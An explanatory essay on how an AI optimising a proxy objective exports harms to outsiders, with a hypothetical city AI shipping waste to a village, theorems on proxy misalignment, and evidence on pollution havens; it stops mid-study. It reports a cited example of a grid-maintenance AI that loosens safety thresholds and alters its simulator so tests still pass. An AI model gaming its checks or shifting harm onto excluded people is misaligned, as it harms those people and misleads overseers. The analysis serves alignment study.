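# Exporting costs outside the boundary of an AI's protected system

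## What does it mean for an AI to export a cost?

An AI system exports a cost when it helps the people its objective covers by shifting a harm onto someone the objective leaves out, rather than by reducing it. Economists have long studied the human version, such as when factories move to countries with lax pollution rules. The AI version requires only an objective that covers some people and not others, and a system competent enough to pursue it well.

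Suppose a city has an AI run its daily services, such as buses, rubbish collection, building permits and repairs. The council scores the AI on the city's harmony, which is roughly how well residents live minus a penalty for how much they quarrel. Residents have long quarrelled over an old waste incinerator by the river. Those who live nearby breathe its smoke and want it shut, while the others want their rubbish disposed of. The AI could fit filters, but that would take money from other services and the quarrel would continue until the work was done. Instead, it closes the incinerator and sends the rubbish to an older, dirtier one in a village outside the city limits. This produces more smoke than before, and the people breathing it are now villagers who were never consulted. The city's harmony score rises sooner than it would have with filters.

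### How to score a city

Welfare economics supplies the usual recipe. Give each resident a number for how well that resident's life is going, multiply each number by a weight, add them up, and subtract something for conflict or instability:

H = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ − λC

Here u is a resident's welfare, w is the weight on that resident's gains and losses, C measures conflict, and λ sets how heavily conflict counts. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two standard ways of combining the welfare terms. The utilitarian method adds them with equal weights, while the Rawlsian method, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off member of society. The choice matters a great deal to a poor resident of the city, but it doesn't affect the villagers, because both methods cover only the n residents on the list.

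Researchers have proposed scores of this kind for AI, and they differ in what they include. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) adds up the weighted flourishing of N individuals and places the total in an AI's objective alongside profit or output. Flourishing has six parts: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The planetary part covers the capacity of ecosystems to sustain life for present and future generations, so the stated boundary is very wide. But the paper defines N only as "population size", without specifying which population. In its worked example, a hypothetical service company brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. The pilot would track the workers closely, while the company "could also" assess effects on customers, the community and the environment. Many broad definitions would probably narrow this way in use, towards the people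 whose data the operator already holds.

Ruan et al. do not want a machine to maximise their index on its own.

They treat it as an aid to human decisions and add safeguards, including a rule that no substantially affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. That rule would protect the villagers if someone had listed them as an affected group.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, come closer to a literal harmony score. Their Societal Stability Score is

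S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the share of building work that the agents complete, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the frequency of aggressive acts. Six agents, each run by a language model, spend 40 turns on a six-by-six grid gathering materials for two projects, and every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates whoever has contributed least. An automated search rewrote the agents' rules to raise the score and reached 0.556, against 0.249 for rules telling the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. The line is tight on every side: six agents, thirty-six squares, forty turns. The grid could be bare on turn 41 and S would not change. But there is also nothing beyond the grid's edge. With no village to burden, the experiment cannot tell us whether a search for stability would burden one.

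Older work on AI tax planners has the same limitation. The planner in *The AI Economist* (2021) learned to set taxes in a simulated economy and achieved higher social welfare than every baseline, including a free market and the US federal tax schedule. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) also scores a planner on a weighted sum of agents' utilities, in a closed economy that no tax money leaves, unlike a real city, whose taxes can affect its neighbours.

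### Insiders, outsiders and the line between them

An AI's *protected system* is the people, places and times whose condition counts in its objective. The *boundary* separates what counts in the objective from what does not. (Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses the word differently, for a layer such as a skin, a fence or a national border that surrounds each living system and that others should respect.) An *outsider* is anyone whom the AI's actions affect but whose welfare has a weight of zero in the formula. Weights between zero and one are also possible.

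The villagers are outsiders, so sending them the smoke is *cost export*, which means improving the protected system's score by moving a harm to outsiders instead of reducing it. Their village is a *cost sink*, a person, place or time where exported costs collect because burdening it lowers the score little or not at all.

An *externality* is broader: it is any effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Korinek and Balwit add the condition that nobody has compensated those people. Externalities can be welcome, as when a research tool produces discoveries worth far more to the public than to its developer. They can also be harms that would never have reached the protected system. Export covers only harm that was heading for an insider and reaches an outsider instead. If the villagers had negotiated over the incinerator and accepted a payment, the smoke would still have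 moved, but it would not be an externality because they would have had a part in the decision.

### Telling export from reduction, accident and attack

An AI exports a cost when its action raises the score inside the boundary and causes a harm that would otherwise have fallen inside to fall outside. The village incinerator meets this test, but filters do not, because they reduce the harm and send none of it outside. Mixed cases are fairly common. If the filters trap toxic ash and a truck then dumps the ash in the village, the city has reduced part of the harm and exported the rest.

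The test doesn't depend on whether the harm grows after the move, as the smoke did, or shrinks. An export that greatly reduces the total harm might be a good idea, but the harmony score would rise just as much if the export increased the total harm.

Accidents that harm outsiders differ from exported costs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) separates the side effects of AI systems, which are often unintentional and unknown, from cases where the reward that benefits the deployer is inherently harmful to another population. Suppose one of the city's buses skids and hits a cyclist from the village. The accident hurts an outsider but doesn't raise the AI's score, so the objective gives the AI no reason to repeat it. With the incinerator, the same change that raises the score causes the harm outside the city. Whether the AI knows about the harm is a poor way to distinguish the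 two cases, because an AI with no map beyond the city limits could still export smoke across them if closing the city's incinerator raised its score.

Exporting a cost differs from a deliberate attack in what the AI intends. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends its final goal and any intermediate outcome that helps it get there. Near-certain side effects count as intended only in a weaker sense, which lawyers call indirect intent. One test is whether the plan would work equally well if the smoke vanished harmlessly before reaching the village. An exporting AI's plan would, since the city's air is clean either way. If the AI were smoking out the villagers so that the city could buy their land cheaply, the plan would not work as well, because it depends on the harm. The difference may not matter to the villagers, but it matters for remedies, because shielding the village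 without burdening the city would leave an exporter no worse off but would deprive an attacker of the harm its plan needs.

### Who, where and when

An objective can leave people out because of who they are, even when they live inside the protected area. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The software's biases are more likely to harm defendants than the tool's buyers. If a developer tuned such a tool only to spare courts the embarrassment of a bad release, the tool could meet that objective by recommending detention too readily, which would harm defendants.

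Traffic engineering has an example of leaving people out according to where they are. Under "perimeter control", traffic lights at the edge of a zone hold cars back when the streets inside are too full. *Multi-gated perimeter flow control for monocentric cities* (2024) calls the inside the "protected network area". *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (2026) sets out one of the simplest controllers, which is an ordinary feedback controller rather than an AI. After each signal cycle, it adjusts the entry rate by comparing the number of vehicles inside with a target. The calculation does not include the number of vehicles waiting outside. Engineers therefore set a minimum entry rate to prevent excessive queues, and the multi-gated version models the outside queues explicitly. Gating shifts some of the delay from drivers inside to drivers waiting at the edge, though it may well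 save time overall because jammed streets move few cars.

An AI can also export costs to the future. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that future generations cannot penalise a company for what it does today, and predicts that AI companies will under-invest in preventing harms to them. Costs exported this way can fall on people who are already alive. If the council scores its AI only up to the next election, the AI can raise the score by skipping bridge repairs and spending the money on something residents notice sooner. The people who later sit in traffic beside a closed bridge may be the same residents, but their delays after the election do not affect the score.

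### Aligned with the council, misaligned with the village

"Alignment" usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds, based on whose goals those are. An AI has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the externalities it imposes on others. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

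Direct alignment takes three steps: the operator works out what she wants, conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into the right actions. All three can succeed with the city AI. The council wanted a harmonious city, wrote that down as a formula, and got it. Better engineering at any of these steps would make the AI better at clearing smoke from the city, but would give it no reason to filter the smoke rather than send it to the village. Korinek and Balwit raise a similar worry about alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, which counts an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The operator may want something that imposes large externalities on everyone else.

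Whether the council's AI really is directly aligned depends on the council. Korinek and Balwit tell one story twice, about a man named Mark who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one telling he carries on regardless, and they class this as a failure of social alignment. In the other he is dismayed, which makes it a failure of direct alignment too, because he gave the system a narrower goal than the one he actually had. The software is the same both times. Likewise, if the council would be horrified to learn about the village, then harmony was a *proxy objective*, a goal that covers only part of what matters, and direct alignment failed. If the council shrugs, direct alignment succeeded. The villagers breathe the same air in either case. (Mark's polarisation is not itself a cost export, since the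 system created the harm rather than moving it. Social misalignment is the larger category.)

Korinek and Balwit also distinguish spheres of social alignment, ranging from a club, a company or a city to a country and the whole world. An AI that faithfully serves every resident of the city can be socially aligned at the city level but misaligned one level up, where the village's interests also count. Calling a system "socially aligned" therefore means little until someone specifies the sphere, and that choice draws a boundary. But larger groups agree on less, so an AI that used the widest sphere and followed only what all of humanity agrees on would have few instructions for running a city.

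Korinek and Balwit also do not treat every burden on outsiders as misalignment. A company whose AI wins customers from a rival imposes a large negative externality on that rival, and most societies allow this so long as the company obeys the law and consumers benefit. The villagers have a much stronger complaint than the rival because they got more smoke than the city got rid of, and no one had invited them to take part under general rules of fair competition.

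## Why would an optimiser harm outsiders it has no wish to harm?

The city's AI gains nothing from making a villager cough. It moved the rubbish because that burdened residents less than any other way of ending the quarrel.

Suppose that continuing to burn the rubbish in the old incinerator would do residents 100 units of harm. Filters and better sorting would cost them 60 units, and the lorries and fuel to ship the rubbish to the village would cost them 10. The AI ships the rubbish because that option is least bad for residents.

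None of those three numbers includes the harm in the village. If that harm is 300 units, the total cost is 310, compared with 60 for cleaning up. If it is 20, the total is 30, half the cost of cleaning up. The AI makes the same choice however large the harm is.

### The export rule

Write h for the harm of keeping the rubbish, c for the cost of cleaning it up, t for the cost of shipping it, and D for the harm that shipping does outside. The AI exports whenever

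t < h and t < c

and D appears nowhere in the rule. Someone who counted villagers and residents equally would ship only if t + D were smaller than both h and c, which here means only if D were below 50. For a D between 50 and 90, shipping is worse overall than cleaning up but still better than leaving the old incinerator running. Above 90, it is worse than doing nothing.

Because the AI gives outsiders zero weight, it will burden them for any saving to residents, however small. Suppose it can ship waste to either of two villages. Shipping to the first costs residents 10 units and does 20 units of harm there, while shipping to the second costs residents 9 and does 300. The AI picks the second, which saves residents 1 unit and does 280 more units of harm to outsiders.

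The rule also depends on the cheapest route the AI can find. A weaker planner that knew only about the incinerator and the filters would have cleaned up. A better planner with the same objective would have discovered the village, and an even better one might have discovered the second village. Outsiders can therefore be worse off when the AI gets better at planning, even if its objective stays the same.

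When D is 20, export reduces the total harm by 30 units, but it leaves the villagers 20 units worse off for a benefit that goes entirely to other people, and nobody asked them. Shipping saves the city 50 units compared with cleaning up, so the city could pay the villagers 20 in full compensation and keep 30. The AI won't propose this, because the payment would lower the residents' welfare and raise nothing that the AI's score includes.

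An optimiser can harm outsiders without deceiving anyone. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) contains a short allegory in which a village tells a genie called Eastly that it values honesty above all else. A wisher makes a greedy but honest wish, and Eastly grants it. The wisher leaves satisfied, while the harm falls on the whole village and takes a long time to appear. Eastly has lied to no one, but it never learned to weigh what granting a wish uses up.

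The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the same genie, along with King Midas, to illustrate the general worry. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising over many variables, with an objective that depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. "Extreme" is a stronger claim than the arithmetic above supports. The waste example involves one decision about one load of rubbish, so the villagers suffer only the harm that load does. It doesn't explain why an AI would keep going until the outsiders are as badly off as they can be.

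### Everything left out ends at its floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model that answers this question in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, or *attributes*, each measuring something that people care about. A utility function U, which rises with every attribute, gives the overall value of a state. Raising any attribute takes more resources, and a state is possible only if the resources it requires stay within a fixed limit, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

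The AI receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. It then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until its objective is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it gets there.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value, U, is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to optimise only revenue and engagement quality. At first, overall value rises along with this proxy. Then it levels off and falls quickly, and the same eventually happens for every other pair of attributes. The constraint on the squares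 explains much of this. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero and the system puts everything into two of them, those two reach about 7.07 each and the total drops to about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind one person with several concerns, but the mathematics doesn't require that. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth offers a reading that fits the city much better, in which different numbers could represent the well-being of different people. This assumes that we can compare welfare between people, which is itself a hard problem. On this reading, the J attributes in the objective stand for the residents, the remaining ones stand for the villagers, and the floor is the worst life a villager can have.

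Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper then applies directly to the villagers. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value.

Suppose the AI has settled on the state with the highest score it can reach, and one villager is still above the floor. Raising any attribute takes resources, so lowering that villager's welfare slightly would free some. The AI could use them to raise a resident's welfare by a small amount without exceeding the resources available. Its score depends on the resident's welfare but not the villager's, so the score would rise, and the original state was not the best one after all. The same argument applies to any villager above the floor, so the final state can have none.

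The proof sets no limit on how much a villager can lose relative to what a resident gains, so the AI will make the trade even if the loss is a thousand times the gain. This trade has the same structure as the choice between the two villages, repeated until the villagers have nothing left to lose.

The theorem covers more than cost export. It also covers an AI taking something from outsiders, as when it drains the village's reservoir to fill the city's swimming pools, rather than passing them a harm that was heading for residents. In cost export, the resource taken is a place to put the harm, such as the village's clean air. Each load of rubbish uses some of it up, and residents gain as long as any remains. But the theorem applies only when someone is missing from the objective altogether. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*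 and find that harmful proxy objectives can exist even when every attribute is included, which is a separate problem.

An AI's caution may protect outsiders when burdening them is risky for insiders, but otherwise it probably won't. The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's remark, arguing that an AI is likely to push the omitted variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real AI does. The same objection would apply to this result. Uncertainty does make a planner hesitate, but the city's AI has reason to hesitate only over risks to its score, such as smoke drifting back over the city or lorries blocking a main road. It has no reason to hesitate when it is unsure what the smoke does to villagers, because no answer would change the score. Neth also sketches a version of the model in which each number is an expected value under uncertainty, and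 the results still hold.

### How much worse does the total get?

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the world as a whole gets worse, because the residents' gains could in principle outweigh the villagers' losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which this cannot happen.

The condition concerns the set of all states that are possible with the available resources and have an overall value of at least u, ignoring the floors for the moment. This set must be *compact* for every u. In ordinary space, a compact set includes its own edge and doesn't run off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, then, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it either requires more resources than are available or becomes bad. By Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if every incomplete objective is dangerous in the following sense. For any u, however low, and any omitted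 attribute, optimising the proxy eventually takes overall value down to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The argument from compactness to disaster resembles the earlier proof. Among the feasible states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one scores highest on the AI's objective. If the AI starts from that state and makes a villager slightly worse off and a resident better off, its score rises. The new state is feasible but scores higher than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The same is true of every other feasible state that scores above that maximum. The floor on the villager's welfare must be low enough that the AI can still make the villager worse off in this last step.

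Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give one set of sufficient conditions for compactness. Value and cost must both be sums with a separate term for each attribute, and the cost of raising each attribute must never drop below some minimum rate. What they call *sensitivity*, roughly how much overall value changes per unit of resource spent on an attribute, must never rise as that attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. With people in place of attributes, this last condition means that a given sum does less for someone who already has a lot. Trades from villagers to residents may be worthwhile at first, but as they continue, the villagers' need for resources grows while the residents' need shrinks.

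Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. He works mostly with an example small enough to check by hand. There are two attributes, x and y, and overall value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is affordable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Let x be the welfare of a resident and y the welfare of a villager. The best feasible state gives each of them about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. An AI that maximises x alone reduces y to its minimum of zero. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

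The total ends at about 4.25, which is a loss if the two people started at (3, 3), for a total of 6, but a gain if they started at (2, 2), for a total of 4. The second case is Neth's first objection. Compactness holds, yet optimisation raised the total because the villager's floor stopped the AI from doing more damage. Theorem 2 predicts a disaster only where some omitted floor is low enough, and real floors may not be that low.

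In the second case, the villager's welfare fell from 2 to 0 while the resident's rose from 2 to 4.25. The total rose from 4 to 4.25 only because the villager's welfare could not fall below 0. If it can fall to −1, the AI will push it there, which raises the resident's welfare only from 4.25 to about 4.29 and leaves the total at about 3.29, below the starting point of 4. With a floor of −10, the villager loses a further nine units, the resident gains less than another 0.04, and the total is about −5.7.

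Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. If u is set at that value, every feasible state is worth at least u. The collection of feasible states worth at least u is then the whole feasible set, which (without the floors) stretches downwards forever and so is not compact. Yet it seems reasonable to think that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Maximising x still pushes the world into the same corner and away from the best state, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

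He also gives a case in which compactness fails and leaving someone out doesn't reduce overall value. Let x + y be at most 5, let overall value be x + 2y, and let the AI maximise y. From (2, 2) it moves to (0, 5), and overall value rises from 6 to 10, the maximum. If x and y are the resources held by two people, the second turns resources into welfare twice as efficiently as the first, so overall value is highest when the second has everything. Whether such a world is acceptable is part of a long-standing dispute about adding up welfare, which a better-designed AI wouldn't settle.

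### Neth's replacement conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that bear more directly on the question. The weaker one, *Minimal Balance*, requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its floor in every feasible state where overall value is highest. By Theorem 1, the AI puts every omitted attribute at its floor, so if Minimal Balance holds, the AI never reaches any of those states.

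Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, only some of whom have a representative. The proxy objective is the best deal for those who are represented. Minimal Balance is then the claim that the best deal for everyone would leave at least something for those who are not. In the case of the village, this is a modest claim, and few people seem likely to reject it.

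But falling short of the best possible state is no great failure, since the world already does. Neth's stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that its fall to the floor would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever happened to everything else. If Actual Balance holds, an AI that fully optimises its proxy eventually does worse than an AI that does nothing. The damage may begin immediately or after a period of improvement.

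In the example, the best state gives the villager 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the two people start. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because the present is worth 6 and no state with the villager at zero is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), where the present is worth only 4. So the conditions classify Neth's two cases correctly, which compactness could not do.

His second objection does not defeat them either. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so squeezing utility between 0 and 1 affects neither. One can accept them without believing that anyone could assign an exact value to a whole city and its neighbours.

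Neth defines two measures of the loss from using the proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best attainable state minus the value of the state that the AI reaches, which is about 2.4 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the present state minus the value of the state that the AI reaches, about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2). If the city could find out how the villagers were faring, and run its AI on everyone's welfare, using less than 2.4 units of value, the city and village together would benefit. The city alone has no such reason to make the effort, since its resident would be worse off.

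Actual Balance is probably plausible for a real city and a real village if the village is large, or if a life at the floor is terrible enough. It's less obvious for a hamlet of forty people beside a city of ten million, at least if overall value is a plain sum, because small improvements for ten million residents could add up to more than the ruin of forty lives. Neth allows overall value to include fairness and justice, and someone who gave these enough importance could restore Actual Balance for the hamlet. But the answer would then depend on a moral view about what the city may do to forty people, which can't be derived from the model.

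Neth disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about when total utility falls. Much of that disagreement matters less to outsiders such as the villagers than to someone calculating the total, because Theorem 1 alone implies that outsiders reach their floor. The theorem requires neither compactness nor balance, but it does require that the AI optimises completely and that hurting outsiders always frees something useful. Real cases can fail to meet either requirement.

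### When the AI leaves outsiders alone

The AI may have no cheap way to move harm outside the protected system. In the waste example, a toll of more than 50 on every shipment would raise the cost of shipping above 60, and the AI would clean up instead. Distance could have the same effect, as could a filter that brought the cost of cleaning up below 10. Some harms, such as a fight between two neighbours over a hedge, can hardly be moved at all. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this corresponds to a world where lowering a villager's welfare frees no resources, so the proof can't get past its first step. But the AI needs only one cheap route, so a toll on the road to one village does little if the AI can use a second village or a river instead.

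Insiders may also depend on outsiders. Suppose the villagers grow the city's vegetables and staff its hospital, so that a fraction r of any harm done to them comes back to residents. Shipping then costs residents t + rD, and the AI ships only if that is below both h and c. With t at 10 and D at 300, the AI stops shipping once r reaches one-sixth, since 10 + 300/6 = 60. If only a tenth of the harm comes back, shipping costs residents 40 and the AI still ships.

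This dependence gives the villagers some protection, but no weight in the AI's objective. The AI looks after them only while the city needs them, roughly as a haulier looks after a lorry. If the city finds another supplier of vegetables and nurses, r falls towards zero and the AI starts shipping the rubbish, although nobody has changed its objective. Villagers who are too old or ill to work for the city never had this protection. It is also weakest for small harms. When D is 20, even an r of 1 would raise the cost of shipping to only 30, and the AI would still ship.

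Finally, the AI may not optimise very hard. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that Russell's remark is likely true when maximising the chosen variables takes them to unusual values, but that things might be different if the variables need only reach plausible values. A council that asked its AI to keep harmony at last year's level might get an AI that never looks outside the city, because ordinary maintenance is enough. Neth adds that an AI may lack the control to push every omitted attribute to its minimum, since other people and events also change the world, though he thinks it unwise to count on this. His results concern the long run and don't show how quickly an AI would reach those minimums.

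Cross and colleagues represent the strength of optimisation by a number, k, which is zero or greater. When k is zero, the AI doesn't change the probabilities of outcomes. As k grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes that score best. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, starts with each outcome's probability before the AI acted, multiplies it by e raised to the power of k times the outcome's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

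We can apply this formula to the waste example. Let the score be minus the cost to residents, and let the harm in the village be 300. Suppose that, without the AI, the city would keep burning its rubbish with probability 90%, clean up with probability 9.9%, and ship the rubbish away with probability 0.1%.

| Strength of optimisation (k) | Keep | Clean up | Ship | Expected total harm, inside and outside |
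|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 96 |
| 0.04 | 63.1% | 34.4% | 2.6% | 92 |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 203 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 309 |

The objective is the same in every row. A little optimisation lowers the expected total harm, because it mostly moves the city from burning its rubbish to cleaning up. Even then, the villagers' expected harm rises from 0.3 units to nearly 8. With more optimisation, the city sends its rubbish to them almost every time.

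*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves something similar in a much more general setting. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. In one illustration, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. An AI acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a very capable one could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would risk a far larger blackout.

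Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when designers can convey very little about what they want, some proxy objective, pursued with the right amount of restraint, does better than the best policy available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designers' preferences. This holds under the mild condition that some of the policies available to that person do better than others. The law guarantees that a suitable objective and degree of restraint exist, but designers would still have to find them. In the waste example, the safe range is narrow, and it disappears if the starting probability of shipping is 1% instead of 0.1% and that of cleaning up is 9%. Expected total harm then rises as soon as k increases.

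## Did strict pollution rules move polluting work to places with weaker ones?

The city's AI ships its rubbish away because that costs residents less than cleaning up. Real polluters face other costs, and economists have spent more than thirty years measuring whether strict environmental rules move polluting work to other countries. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* dates the debate to the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) put firms in the United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in Mexico, which had weaker pollution rules. Critics expected the agreement to cause an environmental disaster in Mexico.

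### A modest claim and a bold one

The *pollution haven effect* occurs when stricter rules in one place shift polluting production or trade elsewhere. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that weak rules largely determine where polluting industry settles, so freer trade will move it from rich countries with strict rules to poor countries with weak ones. The effect can occur even if the hypothesis is false. For example, a country with iron ore, ports and plenty of capital may keep exporting steel under strict rules, but somewhat less than before.

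Pollution rules cost most firms little, which weakens the hypothesis that strict rules move polluting work to places with weaker ones. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, report that between 1977 and 1986 the average American manufacturing sector spent 1.22% of its value added on running pollution controls. (Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of its materials.) Suppose wages make up half of value added. Moving to a country where the same labor costs 10% less would then save a firm 5% of value added, about four times what it could save by switching off all its pollution controls. The need for capital often favors staying in rich countries, since many polluting industries use a lot of it and rich countries have the most.

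Moving is also expensive. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the industries with the largest pollution costs are the hardest to move. A steel mill or a cement works, for example, depends on nearby infrastructure and customers. After allowing for this, they found that pollution costs did raise imports from developing countries, and imports in the polluting industries that could move easily.

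### Imports from Mexico and Canada

Comparing industries at a single moment gives a misleading answer. The 20 American sectors with the highest pollution costs spent 4.8% of value added on them, and the 20 with the lowest spent 0.12%. Relative to sector size, US net imports from Mexico were higher in the low-cost group, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was reversed for Canada. Taken at face value, this would mean Americans were sending polluting work to Canada, which was rich and had fairly strict rules, and cleaner work to Mexico, which was poor and had lax ones. Levinson and Taylor think it more likely that Mexico was good at labour-intensive work, which is relatively clean, and Canada at industries based on natural resources, which are relatively dirty.

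They therefore followed about 130 sectors over ten years and found that net imports from both Mexico and Canada grew most in the sectors where pollution costs grew most. When a sector's pollution costs rose by one percentage point of value added, net imports from Mexico rose by 0.064 percentage points of American shipments, and net imports from Canada rose by 0.53 percentage points.

Even these figures are probably too low. Each sector lumps together several industries, some dirtier than others. If the dirtiest of them moves abroad, the ones left behind are cleaner, and the sector's average spending on pollution control falls. Imports rise while the measured cost of regulation falls, which looks like the opposite of a pollution haven effect. To get around this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's pollution control costs from the incomes of the states where it was located and the pollution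 that other industries produced there. These should influence how strictly a state regulates without directly influencing what a sector trades with Mexico. Using the predicted costs raised the estimates to 0.144 for Mexico and 0.792 for Canada.

For the average sector, this means rising pollution costs added about $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, or roughly 10% of the growth in trade over the period. For the 20 sectors whose costs rose most, the same calculation gives $82 million from Mexico, more than half the growth in those sectors' trade with Mexico. Levinson and Taylor warn that an estimate fitted to average sectors may not hold for such extreme ones. Their predictors also fail a standard statistical check on whether they affect trade only through pollution costs. The effect kept the same sign in every variation they tried, so I trust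 its direction more than its size.

Canada, which was hardly a haven, accounts for the larger flow. That fits the modest claim much better than the bold one. More recent work on a poorer region points the same way. *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (ProMarket, 2026) summarises Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor's study of South Asia's trade with the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The hypothesis should do well there because the gap in rules is wide and lasting. Some of South Asia's pollution-intensive exports did expand, as they would if dirty industry were moving there, but the pattern was weaker and less robust in industry-level tests. The two economists think that demand, supply chains and the region's other advantages explain the change at least as well as regulation does. Their article gives no effect sizes, so its results are hard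 to compare with the American estimates.

### How American factories became cleaner

A country's pollution can fall because it makes less, makes different things, or makes the same things more cleanly. A country that makes 10 units of steel, at 5 tonnes of smoke each, and 10 units of furniture, at 1 tonne each, emits 60 tonnes. If half the steelmaking moves abroad and the country makes 5 more units of furniture instead, its total drops to 40. If the steelmakers stay and fit filters that cut their smoke to 3 tonnes a unit, the total also drops to 40. The air at home is equally clean in both cases, but in the first, making the other 5 units of steel abroad still emits 25 tonnes, or more if the foreign mills are dirtier.

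Between 1990 and 2008, air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60% while output grew substantially. In *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, Shapiro and Walker (2018) found that the fall came mainly from lower emissions per unit of the same products, not from a change in what American factories made. To explain the fall, they built a model of trade and pollution that treats regulation as an implicit tax on each unit of pollution, set at the level that would produce manufacturers' actual behavior. In the model, that tax doubled over the period, and the change in regulation accounts for most of the fall, far more than trade or productivity. The 2015 version of the paper put regulation's share at 75% or more.

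This is strong evidence against the idea that rich countries cleaned their air mainly by moving polluting production abroad. But a comparison within products could count some outsourcing as cleaner production. A carmaker that stops casting its own engine blocks and buys them from abroad still makes cars, with less smoke per car. Trade could also play a large role in a particular industry even if its overall role is small. Pollution havens should be easiest to find in industries where cleaning up is expensive and moving is cheap, such as car battery recycling.

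### American batteries and Mexican newborns

Nearly all lead-acid batteries go to recyclers, who melt down the lead for new ones. This releases lead into the air, and exposure can stunt growth in the womb and lower a child's IQ. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) examines the effects on both sides of the border.

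The study first compared American air monitors within two miles of a plant that emitted lead, some in places where the air had exceeded the new limit and others in places where it already complied. Relative to the complying places, lead in the places over the limit fell by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, a drop of 44%. Most of the plants responsible were battery recyclers.

The recyclers could have achieved all of this with filters and enclosed buildings. By one estimate, meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants a total of $9.6 million a year. But exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dates the change in trend to between May and August 2009. In Mexico, the value added of battery recyclers grew by 62% from 2003 to 2008 and by 243% from 2008 to 2013. Over the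 same two periods, the value added of similar industries grew by 78% and then fell by 2%.

Tanaka and colleagues then compared the birth weights of babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those of babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away, before and after 2009. Both groups of mothers lived in much the same towns, so a recession or a change in local health care should have affected them alike. Their preferred version compares mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. The share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%.

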